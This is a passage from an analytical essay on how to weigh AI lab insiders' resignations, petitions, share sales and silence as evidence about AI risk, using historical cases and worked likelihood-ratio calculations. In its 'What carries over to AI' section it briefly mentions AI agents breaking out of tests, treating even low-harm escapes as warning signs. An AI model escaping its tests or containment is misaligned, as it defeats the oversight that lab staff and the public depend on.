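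*Internal Boeing messages say 737 Max was ‘designed by clowns’* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) shows that two Boeing employees whose messages seem to predict the 737 MAX crashes were discussing the flight simulators that airlines used to train pilots. *Messages show Boeing employees slid 737 Max problems past FAA* (Koenig, 2020) shortened their exchange to a refusal to let their family ride on a 737 MAX, which made it sound more prophetic than it was. The employees were partly right, because poor preparation of pilots contributed to the crashes, but the messages don't show that they foresaw what the software would do.

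Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, had come closer to the real danger. He had told another pilot that MCAS was behaving wildly in a simulator, according to Good Morning America's *Incredibly damning Boeing documents reveal 737 Max concerns*. Yet he also vowed to go "face to face" with any regulator who tried to require simulator training, as Roll Call's *Emails show Boeing employees derided FAA and worried about 737 Max simulators* (2020) reports. His lawyer said that he had been describing a fault in the simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers. Forkner had perhaps the best early evidence of the danger but apparently didn't recognize it as such.

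In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 program that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and asked him to stop the production line. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing airplane. Investigators blamed the two 737 MAX crashes that followed mainly on the design of the software and its approval, not on factory mistakes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at the same factory had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died. Pierson was right that the factory was letting dangerous mistakes through, although he had been wrong about the most likely cause of the next disaster.

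The employees who complained in private messages risked little, but they also had nobody to impress, which is a reason to believe they meant it. It is hard to measure how often such complaints prove right, though. Investigators read Boeing's messages because two planes had crashed, and nobody has searched the messages of engineers whose planes never crashed for similar remarks about keeping their families off them.

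### Exxon and the oil platforms

In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists began briefing its executives on global warming. The scientists risked little, because forecasting the climate was their job and the company let them publish in scientific journals.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes scored the warming forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the test. The average forecast was 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what followed. The study is especially useful because it covers the inaccurate forecasts as well as the accurate ones.

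What oil companies built was a better guide to what they expected from global warming than what they said in public. In 1997, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been 20 years before. But Amy Lieberman and Susanne Rust reported in *Big Oil braced for global warming while it fought regulations* (2015) that Shell had decided in 1989 to raise a North Sea gas platform by a meter or two because of rising seas. In the 1990s, the design for a Mobil-led gas project off Nova Scotia allowed for half a meter of sea-level rise from global warming. Shell, Mobil and Exxon all belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the science and lobbied against limits on emissions.

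The platform designs show that the companies took warming seriously as a possibility, which their public statements often denied, but they don't show that anyone was sure of it. If the extra height costs $10 million and a flooded platform would cost $1 billion, for example, a sensible engineer who thinks the chance of flooding is above 1% will add the height.

Exxon's scientists also knew little that outsiders didn't. Supran and colleagues found that the company's forecasts were about as good as those of independent scientists at the time. A member of the public could have learned almost as much about the climate from university research. The company mainly hid the fact that its own experts agreed with that research.

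### The Manhattan Project

Almost everyone who built the atomic bomb stayed until it was finished, including many who had doubts about using it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would build one first. He asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for moral reasons.

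Rotblat explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that security officers had a file falsely accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and said he was worried about his wife in Poland. So the project's one famous resignation over conscience looked to them like a family matter. He thought that others had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped to save American lives, or feared for their careers, and that most had no moral scruples.

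A poll in July 1945 suggests that doubts were common by then. The chemist Farrington Daniels asked 150 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory how the United States should use the bomb against Japan:

- **15%** wanted to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective
- **46%** wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use
- **26%** wanted a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender
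- **11%** wanted a public demonstration but no military use
- **2%** wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war

The phrase "military demonstration in Japan" was so vague that supporters and opponents of the bombing could both claim the largest group. But few of these people wanted to use the bomb without restraint, and they went on working.

In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. They warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Truman apparently did not see the petition before Hiroshima. A committee of Chicago scientists had also predicted an arms race, and they were right, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The devastation that Szilard's group feared has not happened in the 81 years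 since the petition, which could mean the fear was exaggerated or the world has been lucky.

The scientists were working under wartime secrecy, and their doubts were about how governments would use a weapon, not about an accident. The case still strongly supports the view that people with very different beliefs will stay in the same job.

### The false alarms that people forget

Accidents lead to investigations, and investigators find the people who gave warning. When nothing happens, the warning stays in a filing cabinet. The following figures are invented, but they show how badly this can mislead. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new technologies will cause a disaster, and that insiders raise a serious alarm about 8 of those 10 and about 99 of the 990 safe ones:

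share of alarms that prove right = 8 ÷ (8 + 99) ≈ 7%

If the public remembers all 8 true alarms but only 2 of the false ones, insiders will seem to be right 80% of the time.

In 2006, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, gave a now-forgotten warning when they refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery. Foam from the fuel tank had destroyed Columbia three years earlier, and they worried that foam might come off other parts of the tank, a risk engineers had rated "probable/catastrophic". They told Harwood that they accepted being overruled because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged (*Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, 2006). Engineers at three NASA centers also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

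Discovery and the next 20 shuttle flights returned safely, but that doesn't make the dissenters wrong. "Probable" meant probable over about 100 flights. If that means a 50% chance, the chance of a disaster in 21 flights was only about 14%, and NASA later improved the part. If the foam had struck a wing, O'Connor and Scolese would probably be as famous as Boisjoly.

Biologists raised a clearer false alarm in 1974, when Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because these might create a dangerous microbe. The request delayed their own work, which made their concern more credible. Scientists resumed the experiments under strict rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up. The feared epidemic never came. James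 Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, signed the request and later thought it had been a mistake. The request was a reasonable precaution at the time, but the researchers apparently overestimated the danger.

In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting to a supposed danger. They accepted only four as genuine false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or still scientifically unsettled. This is some evidence that people dismiss warnings as false alarms too easily. The study can't be used to estimate how often insiders are right, because its list covers alarms that had already become public controversies, and many came from outside scientists.

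A better study would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers could take every safety complaint that nuclear or aviation workers made in a given year and follow each one for decades. They would also have to account for warnings that prevented accidents, because a plant that fixed a dangerous fault in time can look the same as one that was never in danger. No such study appears to exist for warnings of catastrophe. Without one, the cases of Boisjoly and Bridenbaugh show that insiders can be right when their employers disagree, but not how often they are.

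### What carries over to AI

Feynman's argument about the O-rings applies quite directly to AI agents that break out of tests. NASA officials noted that gas had burned only a third of the way through a ring and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the joint. An AI agent's escape is a similar sign, even if it does limited harm. A lab that cites the limited harm as reassurance is making NASA's mistake, unless it can explain why the next escape will be no worse.

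The General Electric engineers' record is also a reason to trust AI researchers more on what they see at work than on whether AI will kill everyone. Minor's expertise in reactor safety gave him no special insight into the future of all life.

The most striking difference is in how worried the managers are. At NASA and Thiokol, managers were less concerned than engineers, and the people in charge of the program put the risk of failure about a thousand times lower than the engineers did. At Anthropic, the chief executive puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, so an outsider can't explain the fear there as complaints from engineers whom management ignores. His concern may mean that the danger is easier to see, or only that people who already feared AI founded the company.

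Above all, extinction has no accident record. Feynman could check NASA's figures against thousands of rocket launches, and Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's against thermometers. Nobody can do that for an event that would leave no one to record it, and years of survival tell us surprisingly little. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is about 90%. If it is 0.01% a year, the chance is 99.9%:

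likelihood ratio for the higher risk after ten safe years = 90% ÷ 99.9% ≈ 0.9

A decade without a catastrophe would barely lower the odds that the frightened insiders are right.

In 1942 the Manhattan Project faced an extinction risk with no past record to consult, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others worked through the physics and found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. They could settle the question before the first test because they had equations for how nuclei and radiation behave. AI researchers have no comparable equations for what a system much more capable than people would do.

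## How to correct for incentives and selection

Outsiders will probably go on reading insiders' behavior for clues about AI, and they can at least avoid the commonest mistakes. A rough procedure has five steps:

1. Name the hypothesis. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to test. "AI has at least a 10% chance of killing most people by 2036" is a hypothesis about danger, and "OpenAI cuts safety tests short to meet launch dates" is one about a company's conduct. A resignation may be good evidence for the second and useless for the first.
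2. Estimate how probable the act would be if the hypothesis were true, then how probable it would be if it were false. Divide the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio.
3. Find out how many people could have done the same thing, and whether outsiders would have heard about it if they had.
4. Put acts with a common cause into one group, and count the group once.
5. Multiply the prior odds by the ratio, then try again with less convenient guesses.

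People usually neglect the second half of step 2. It is easier to imagine why a frightened researcher would resign than why a calm one would, but the ratio depends equally on both.

The rates in the following examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real rates, and changing them changes the answers a lot.

### Who joins a lab

Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to work at frontier labs, and 200 of them worry about a catastrophe. Suppose also that one lab deters worried people and another attracts them.

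| | Lab that puts worried people off | Lab that attracts them |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people who join | 5% of 200 = 10 | 40% of 200 = 80 |
| Other people who join | 20% of 800 = 160 | 10% of 800 = 80 |
| Worried share of the staff | 10 of 170, or 6% | 80 of 160, or 50% |

Both labs hired from the same 1,000 people, and nobody learned anything about AI in the process, so the difference between 6% and 50% comes from hiring. An outsider who polled either lab to find out what qualified people think would get a badly wrong answer, since the true figure is 20%. A poll of theologians on whether God exists has the same flaw.

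In odds, the distortion is a single multiplication:

odds among staff = odds among qualified people × (joining rate of the worried ÷ joining rate of the rest)  
first lab = 1/4 × (5% ÷ 20%) = 1/16  
second lab = 1/4 × (40% ÷ 10%) = 1

An outsider who knew the joining rates could correct for this by dividing by them. Nobody knows them for a real lab, so it is better to look for something that hiring doesn't affect. Suppose a quarter of the calm people at each lab become worried after a frightening test result. The worried share rises from 6% to 29% at the first lab and from 50% to 63% at the second. Those shares still depend on who joined, but the fraction of calm people who changed their minds is 25% at both labs.

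To measure that fraction, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, because a growing lab's staff changes quickly. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Suppose half of a lab's first 500 employees were worried, but 20% of the next 4,500 were. The worried share would fall from 50% to 23% even though nobody had become less worried.

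Fast growth also makes it hard to test Samuel Marks's impression that senior staff are more concerned. Kedrosky argued that employees' finances may depend on when they joined, because newer employees got their stock at much higher prices. So senior staff may differ from junior staff in wealth, when they were hired, and what they see, and a simple comparison of the two groups can't separate these factors.

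### Who leaves, and who makes the news

Suppose a firm has 5,000 staff, and each year 1 in every 1,000 resigns publicly over safety if the danger from AI is low, and 3 in every 1,000 if it is high. That would average 5 such resignations a year if the danger is low and 15 if it is high. If people decide independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each possible total.

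The chance of at least one resignation is 99.3% if the danger is low and above 99.9% if it is high. The ratio between them is about 1.01, so an outsider who reads that somebody has quit in protest has learned almost nothing. The total for the year is much more useful:

likelihood ratio for n resignations = (15 ÷ 5)ⁿ × e⁻⁽¹⁵⁻⁵⁾ = 3ⁿ × e⁻¹⁰

| Public safety resignations in a year | Likelihood ratio for high danger |
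|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 24 |

Each extra resignation triples the ratio, so the evidence favors low danger up to nine resignations and high danger from ten onward. Five dramatic resignations in a year would therefore be strong evidence that the danger is low, although people reading the news would be unlikely to see it that way.

These ratios are too extreme in both directions, because they assume that staff would notice a high danger. The mortgage traders didn't notice theirs. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that staff would notice, and that otherwise they would behave as if the danger were low:

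twelve resignations = 10% × 24 + 90% × 1 ≈ 3.3  
five resignations = 10% × 0.01 + 90% × 1 ≈ 0.9

The result also depends heavily on how often people would resign if the danger were low. Suppose the firm is badly run, and 2 in every 1,000 employees would quit over safety anyway because they don't trust the management. Twelve resignations then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 instead of 24. This illustrates the fourth view, that an outsider who ignores the company's conduct will take resignations caused by bad management as evidence that the technology is dangerous.

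Real rates are surely lower than these. Nolan wrote in September that Anthropic had largely avoided such public rebukes, which had mostly hit OpenAI. Its two best-known departures of 2026 were those of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon. If the rates are a tenth of those above, a firm of 5,000 should expect 0.5 public safety resignations a year if the danger is low and 1.5 if it is high:

one resignation = 3 × e⁻¹ ≈ 1.1  
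two resignations = 9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 3.3

An outsider who starts at 20% would end at about 22% after one resignation and 45% after two, so the result depends heavily on whether Sharma's counts. His letter gave no specific safety complaint, so an outsider who had defined a safety resignation beforehand would probably have left him out. Choosing the definition afterwards could produce either answer, which is a good reason to do step 1 first.

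Coxon's sacrifice should also be compared with how many people ordinarily leave Anthropic before vesting. If the company has grown at a steady percentage rate, a median tenure of nine months means that about 37% of its staff, or roughly 2,000 people, have been there for less than six months, the wait before vesting when Coxon left. If they leave at Anthropic's usual rate of about 11% a year, about 200 people a year would leave before vesting, and hardly anyone would hear about them.

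The 11% figure is rough. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that the retention data behind it come from SignalFire, which followed people hired between 2021 and early 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller. The prospect of a listing may also have kept newer recruits from leaving. But leaving before vesting probably isn't rare in itself. Coxon was unusual because he explained himself in public and left the industry.

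News coverage also distorts the evidence. Suppose a firm has five public resignations over safety every year, and reporters normally write about one. Then one resignation goes viral, editors become interested, and reporters write about three the next year. Coverage has tripled even though the number of resignations hasn't changed. Outsiders should therefore count resignations from sources that don't depend on headlines, such as LinkedIn profiles and farewell posts, and use the same method every year.

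Resignations also change the mix of views among the staff who remain. If 30% of the worried people and 10% of the others leave the second lab in the hiring example, 56 worried people and 72 others are left. A survey would show that the worried share had fallen from 50% to 44%, and a spokesperson could truthfully say that concern among the staff had declined.

### When people leave together

The calculation for twelve resignations assumed that twelve people made up their minds separately. Suppose instead that they left in four groups of three. If all safety resignations come in threes, the firm should expect 1.67 groups a year if the danger is low and 5 if it is high:

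likelihood ratio = 3⁴ × e⁻³·³³ ≈ 2.9

The same twelve people are now much weaker evidence. The table shows where each assumption would leave an outsider who began at 20%.

| Assumption about the twelve resignations | Expected number, low and high danger | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve separate decisions | 5 and 15 people | 24 | 86% |
| Four groups of three | 1.67 and 5 groups | 3 | 42% |
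| One group of twelve | 0.42 and 1.25 groups | 1.3 | 25% |
| Twelve separate decisions at a badly run firm | 10 and 15 people | 0.9 | 18% |

Researchers often leave in groups. In June, the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and two colleagues from the AlphaFold project soon followed him, Nolan reported. In August, four of Google's most senior researchers, including its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to start one company. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, described people setting up on their own and "bringing some of their friends with them". An outsider could easily count these seven departures as separate verdicts on Google, but there may have been only two decisions, which the others followed. None of the seven left in protest over safety, but people who do may also bring friends with them.

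A shared team or manager, a shared destination, or a common trigger such as a reorganization is a better sign that people who left are a group than leaving at the same time. Sharma and Zoë Hitzig left their jobs in the same week of February, and Entrepreneur covered them in one story, but Sharma worked at Anthropic and Hitzig at OpenAI, and Hitzig's complaint was about advertising.

The departures from OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 had several of those signs. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of 30 people left, compared with the 4 or so expected from ordinary turnover. If each person decided independently, the chance of ordinary turnover producing 14 or more departures was about 1 in 13,000. If people tended to leave in groups of three or four, it was about 1 in 34. Allowing for such groups, the departures are still good evidence that something was wrong at OpenAI, but not proof.

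### What share of staff signed "Pacing the Frontier"

According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the July statement. Its more than 1,300 signatures therefore came from a single campaign.

On the evening of the first day, the AI researcher Andrew Trask counted the names on the statement and compared them with each company's staff on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The last column of the table is based on a guess that only half the staff had a real chance to sign, because the rest never saw the statement or assumed it was meant for researchers.

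| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of all staff | Share if half could have signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8% |

On the first-day list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers, 93% came from these three companies. If that proportion held for the August count of 1,324, a little under 5% of the three companies' staff had signed by then. Among eligible staff, the share was probably between 5% and 10%, and about twice that at Anthropic.

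The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask's staff count seems to cover only DeepMind, but people from elsewhere in Google also signed, including someone in its cloud business. Alphabet, Google's parent, had nearly 200,000 employees, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). If all of them were eligible to sign, the share who signed would fall from 1.9% to 0.1%.

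The same problem affects the February letter on military AI that Axios was covering. An early count found more than 160 signers from Google, which is 0.08% of Alphabet or 1.6% of a company the size of DeepMind. Each signature was a stronger signal than a July one, because the signers were pressing their employers to change course rather than agreeing with them. But the letter was about military use, so the signatures were signals about conduct.

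Even if we knew exactly what share of employees signed, we couldn't tell how many are worried. Suppose that 5% of Anthropic's calm employees would sign such a statement to be agreeable. If 30% of the worried ones would sign, a total of 9.8% means about a fifth of the staff are worried. If only 12% of the worried ones would sign, because most people ignore petitions, the same total means more than two-thirds are.

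Senior people were much more likely to sign. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the biggest names did, and thinks the organizers concentrated on them. If so, the list is not a good test of whether concern rises with seniority, because a chief scientist who gets a personal call is more likely to sign than an engineer who sees a link.

A formula from survey statistics shows how little the later names add. Let n be the number of people and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they all make the same mistake:

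equivalent number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 1,324 people and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their opinions, the effective number of independent opinions is about 10. Doubling the number of people leaves it at about 10. People with as much in common as lab employees could easily have a correlation that high.

The simplest approach is to treat the whole statement as one event. An outsider might think that a statement this mild, with the companies' approval, would have a 60% chance of attracting a thousand signatures if the danger is serious and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a starting estimate of 20% that the danger is serious to 33%. Someone who thinks the companies' approval would have produced a thousand signatures whether or not the danger is serious should use a ratio closer to 1.

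### Corrections for each kind of act

The table applies the procedure to seven common acts, and separates evidence about danger from evidence about a company's conduct or commercial prospects.

| Act | Main alternative explanation | Correction | What it mostly bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving before vesting | A better offer, or enough money from elsewhere | Subtract what the person gains from the new job and still holds in other labs; check whether they left the industry | Danger if they left the industry and said why; otherwise conduct |
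| Leaving after vesting | They can now afford to stop, or had been waiting for the date | Compare with how many people usually leave just after vesting | Conduct, and danger only weakly |
| Moving to a rival | Pay, shares before a listing, computing power, friends | Compare moves in both directions, allow for company size, and count people who move together once | Conduct and commercial prospects of the old employer |
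| Signing with the employer's approval | Pleasing management, or a colleague sent the link | Divide by eligible staff, treat the letter as one event, and read the comments | Danger, weakly |
| Selling shares | Taxes, a house, spreading savings, or the end of a lock-up | Compare with how much the person was allowed to sell and with their past trades | Commercial prospects |
| Staying | Pay, or a belief that their own work helps | Compare with ordinary turnover, and ask what they think would change if they left | Their view of their own effect; danger very weakly |
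| Silence | A contract, fear of dismissal, or indifference | Estimate how likely they would have been to speak if worried | Almost nothing if speaking is costly; otherwise danger or conduct |

The row on selling will soon matter at Anthropic. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing of November 10 listed the earliest dates on which holders of restricted shares may be able to resell them. Employees who have waited years for cash will sell on those dates whatever they think of AI, and some headlines will present the sales as a loss of confidence.

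Suppose staff sell $20 billion of shares in the week after the annual results. They held about $232 billion at the listing, and they can sell roughly 35% of that once the results are out, or $81 billion at the listing price. They would therefore have sold about a quarter of what they could. To interpret that, an outsider would need to know how much employees of other newly listed technology companies sold at the same stage. Even then, the comparison would be evidence about the shares rather than about AI risk.

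For people who leave, the best correction is often to wait and see what they do next. If a researcher resigns with a warning about extinction but is training models for a competitor within months, his resignation is probably better evidence about his old employer than about his fear of AI. If he is still out of the industry two years later and has turned down several offers, the resignation looks like much better evidence of fear than it did at the time.

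### Data that would replace the guesses

An anonymous survey of lab staff would do the most good, because it would measure beliefs directly and outsiders could stop guessing at them from career moves. Employees would have to trust the anonymity, and statisticians have an old trick for that. Each person privately flips a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they truthfully answer a question such as "Do you think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill most people by 2036?" A "yes" then incriminates nobody, since the coin may have produced it, but the total is still informative:

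share answering yes = 50% + 50% × share who believe it

If 62% say yes, about 24% believe it. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, roughly twice what direct questions would give. It seems reasonable to accept the larger margin in exchange for honest answers.

Low response rates would be harder to fix. If 15% of the staff reply and half of those are worried, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. If 60% reply and half are worried, the range narrows to between 30% and 70%, which is still wide. A researcher would learn more by choosing 300 employees at random and reminding them until nearly all had answered than by sending an open invitation to 5,000.

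Labs could also publish how many people leave each team every year. If alignment researchers left a lab at three times the rate of its other researchers, year after year, outsiders would know where to ask questions. They can already work out some of this from public information. Zeki uses it to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and found that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper had left DeepMind. Nolan described these as heavy losses, but the paper came out in 2021, and losing 13 of 29 people over five years works out to about 11% a year, almost exactly DeepMind's ordinary rate of leaving. Anyone could run the same check in an afternoon on the people named on a lab's safety papers.

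Departure rates don't show why people left. Employers hold exit interviews, but a departing researcher who wants a reference and a place in the next share sale has good reason to give a harmless explanation. An independent body could interview everyone who leaves, not just those who protest, perhaps six months later and with the same questions each time. It could ask whether they left mainly over pay, the managers, the company's safety practices or fear of the technology, and whether they would have stayed if a different company had been building the same models. The body could publish yearly totals for each lab, combining small teams to prevent anyone from identifying individuals.

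With those totals, an outsider could replace the invented rates of 1 and 3 per 1,000 with a real baseline. This would take several years, since there would be nothing to compare a single year's figure with. The outsider would still have to estimate half of the ratio, because nobody can observe the rate in a world where the danger is known to be high.

Executive share sales are the easiest of these data to get and the least useful for judging danger. Officers of listed companies already report their trades, but OpenAI's executives will have to do so only if their company lists. A private lab could volunteer the figures, along with how much each executive had been allowed to sell. It should also disclose when each executive decided to sell, because executives often schedule sales months ahead. If a chief executive sells in June under a plan made in January, the sale was not a response to May's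 test results.
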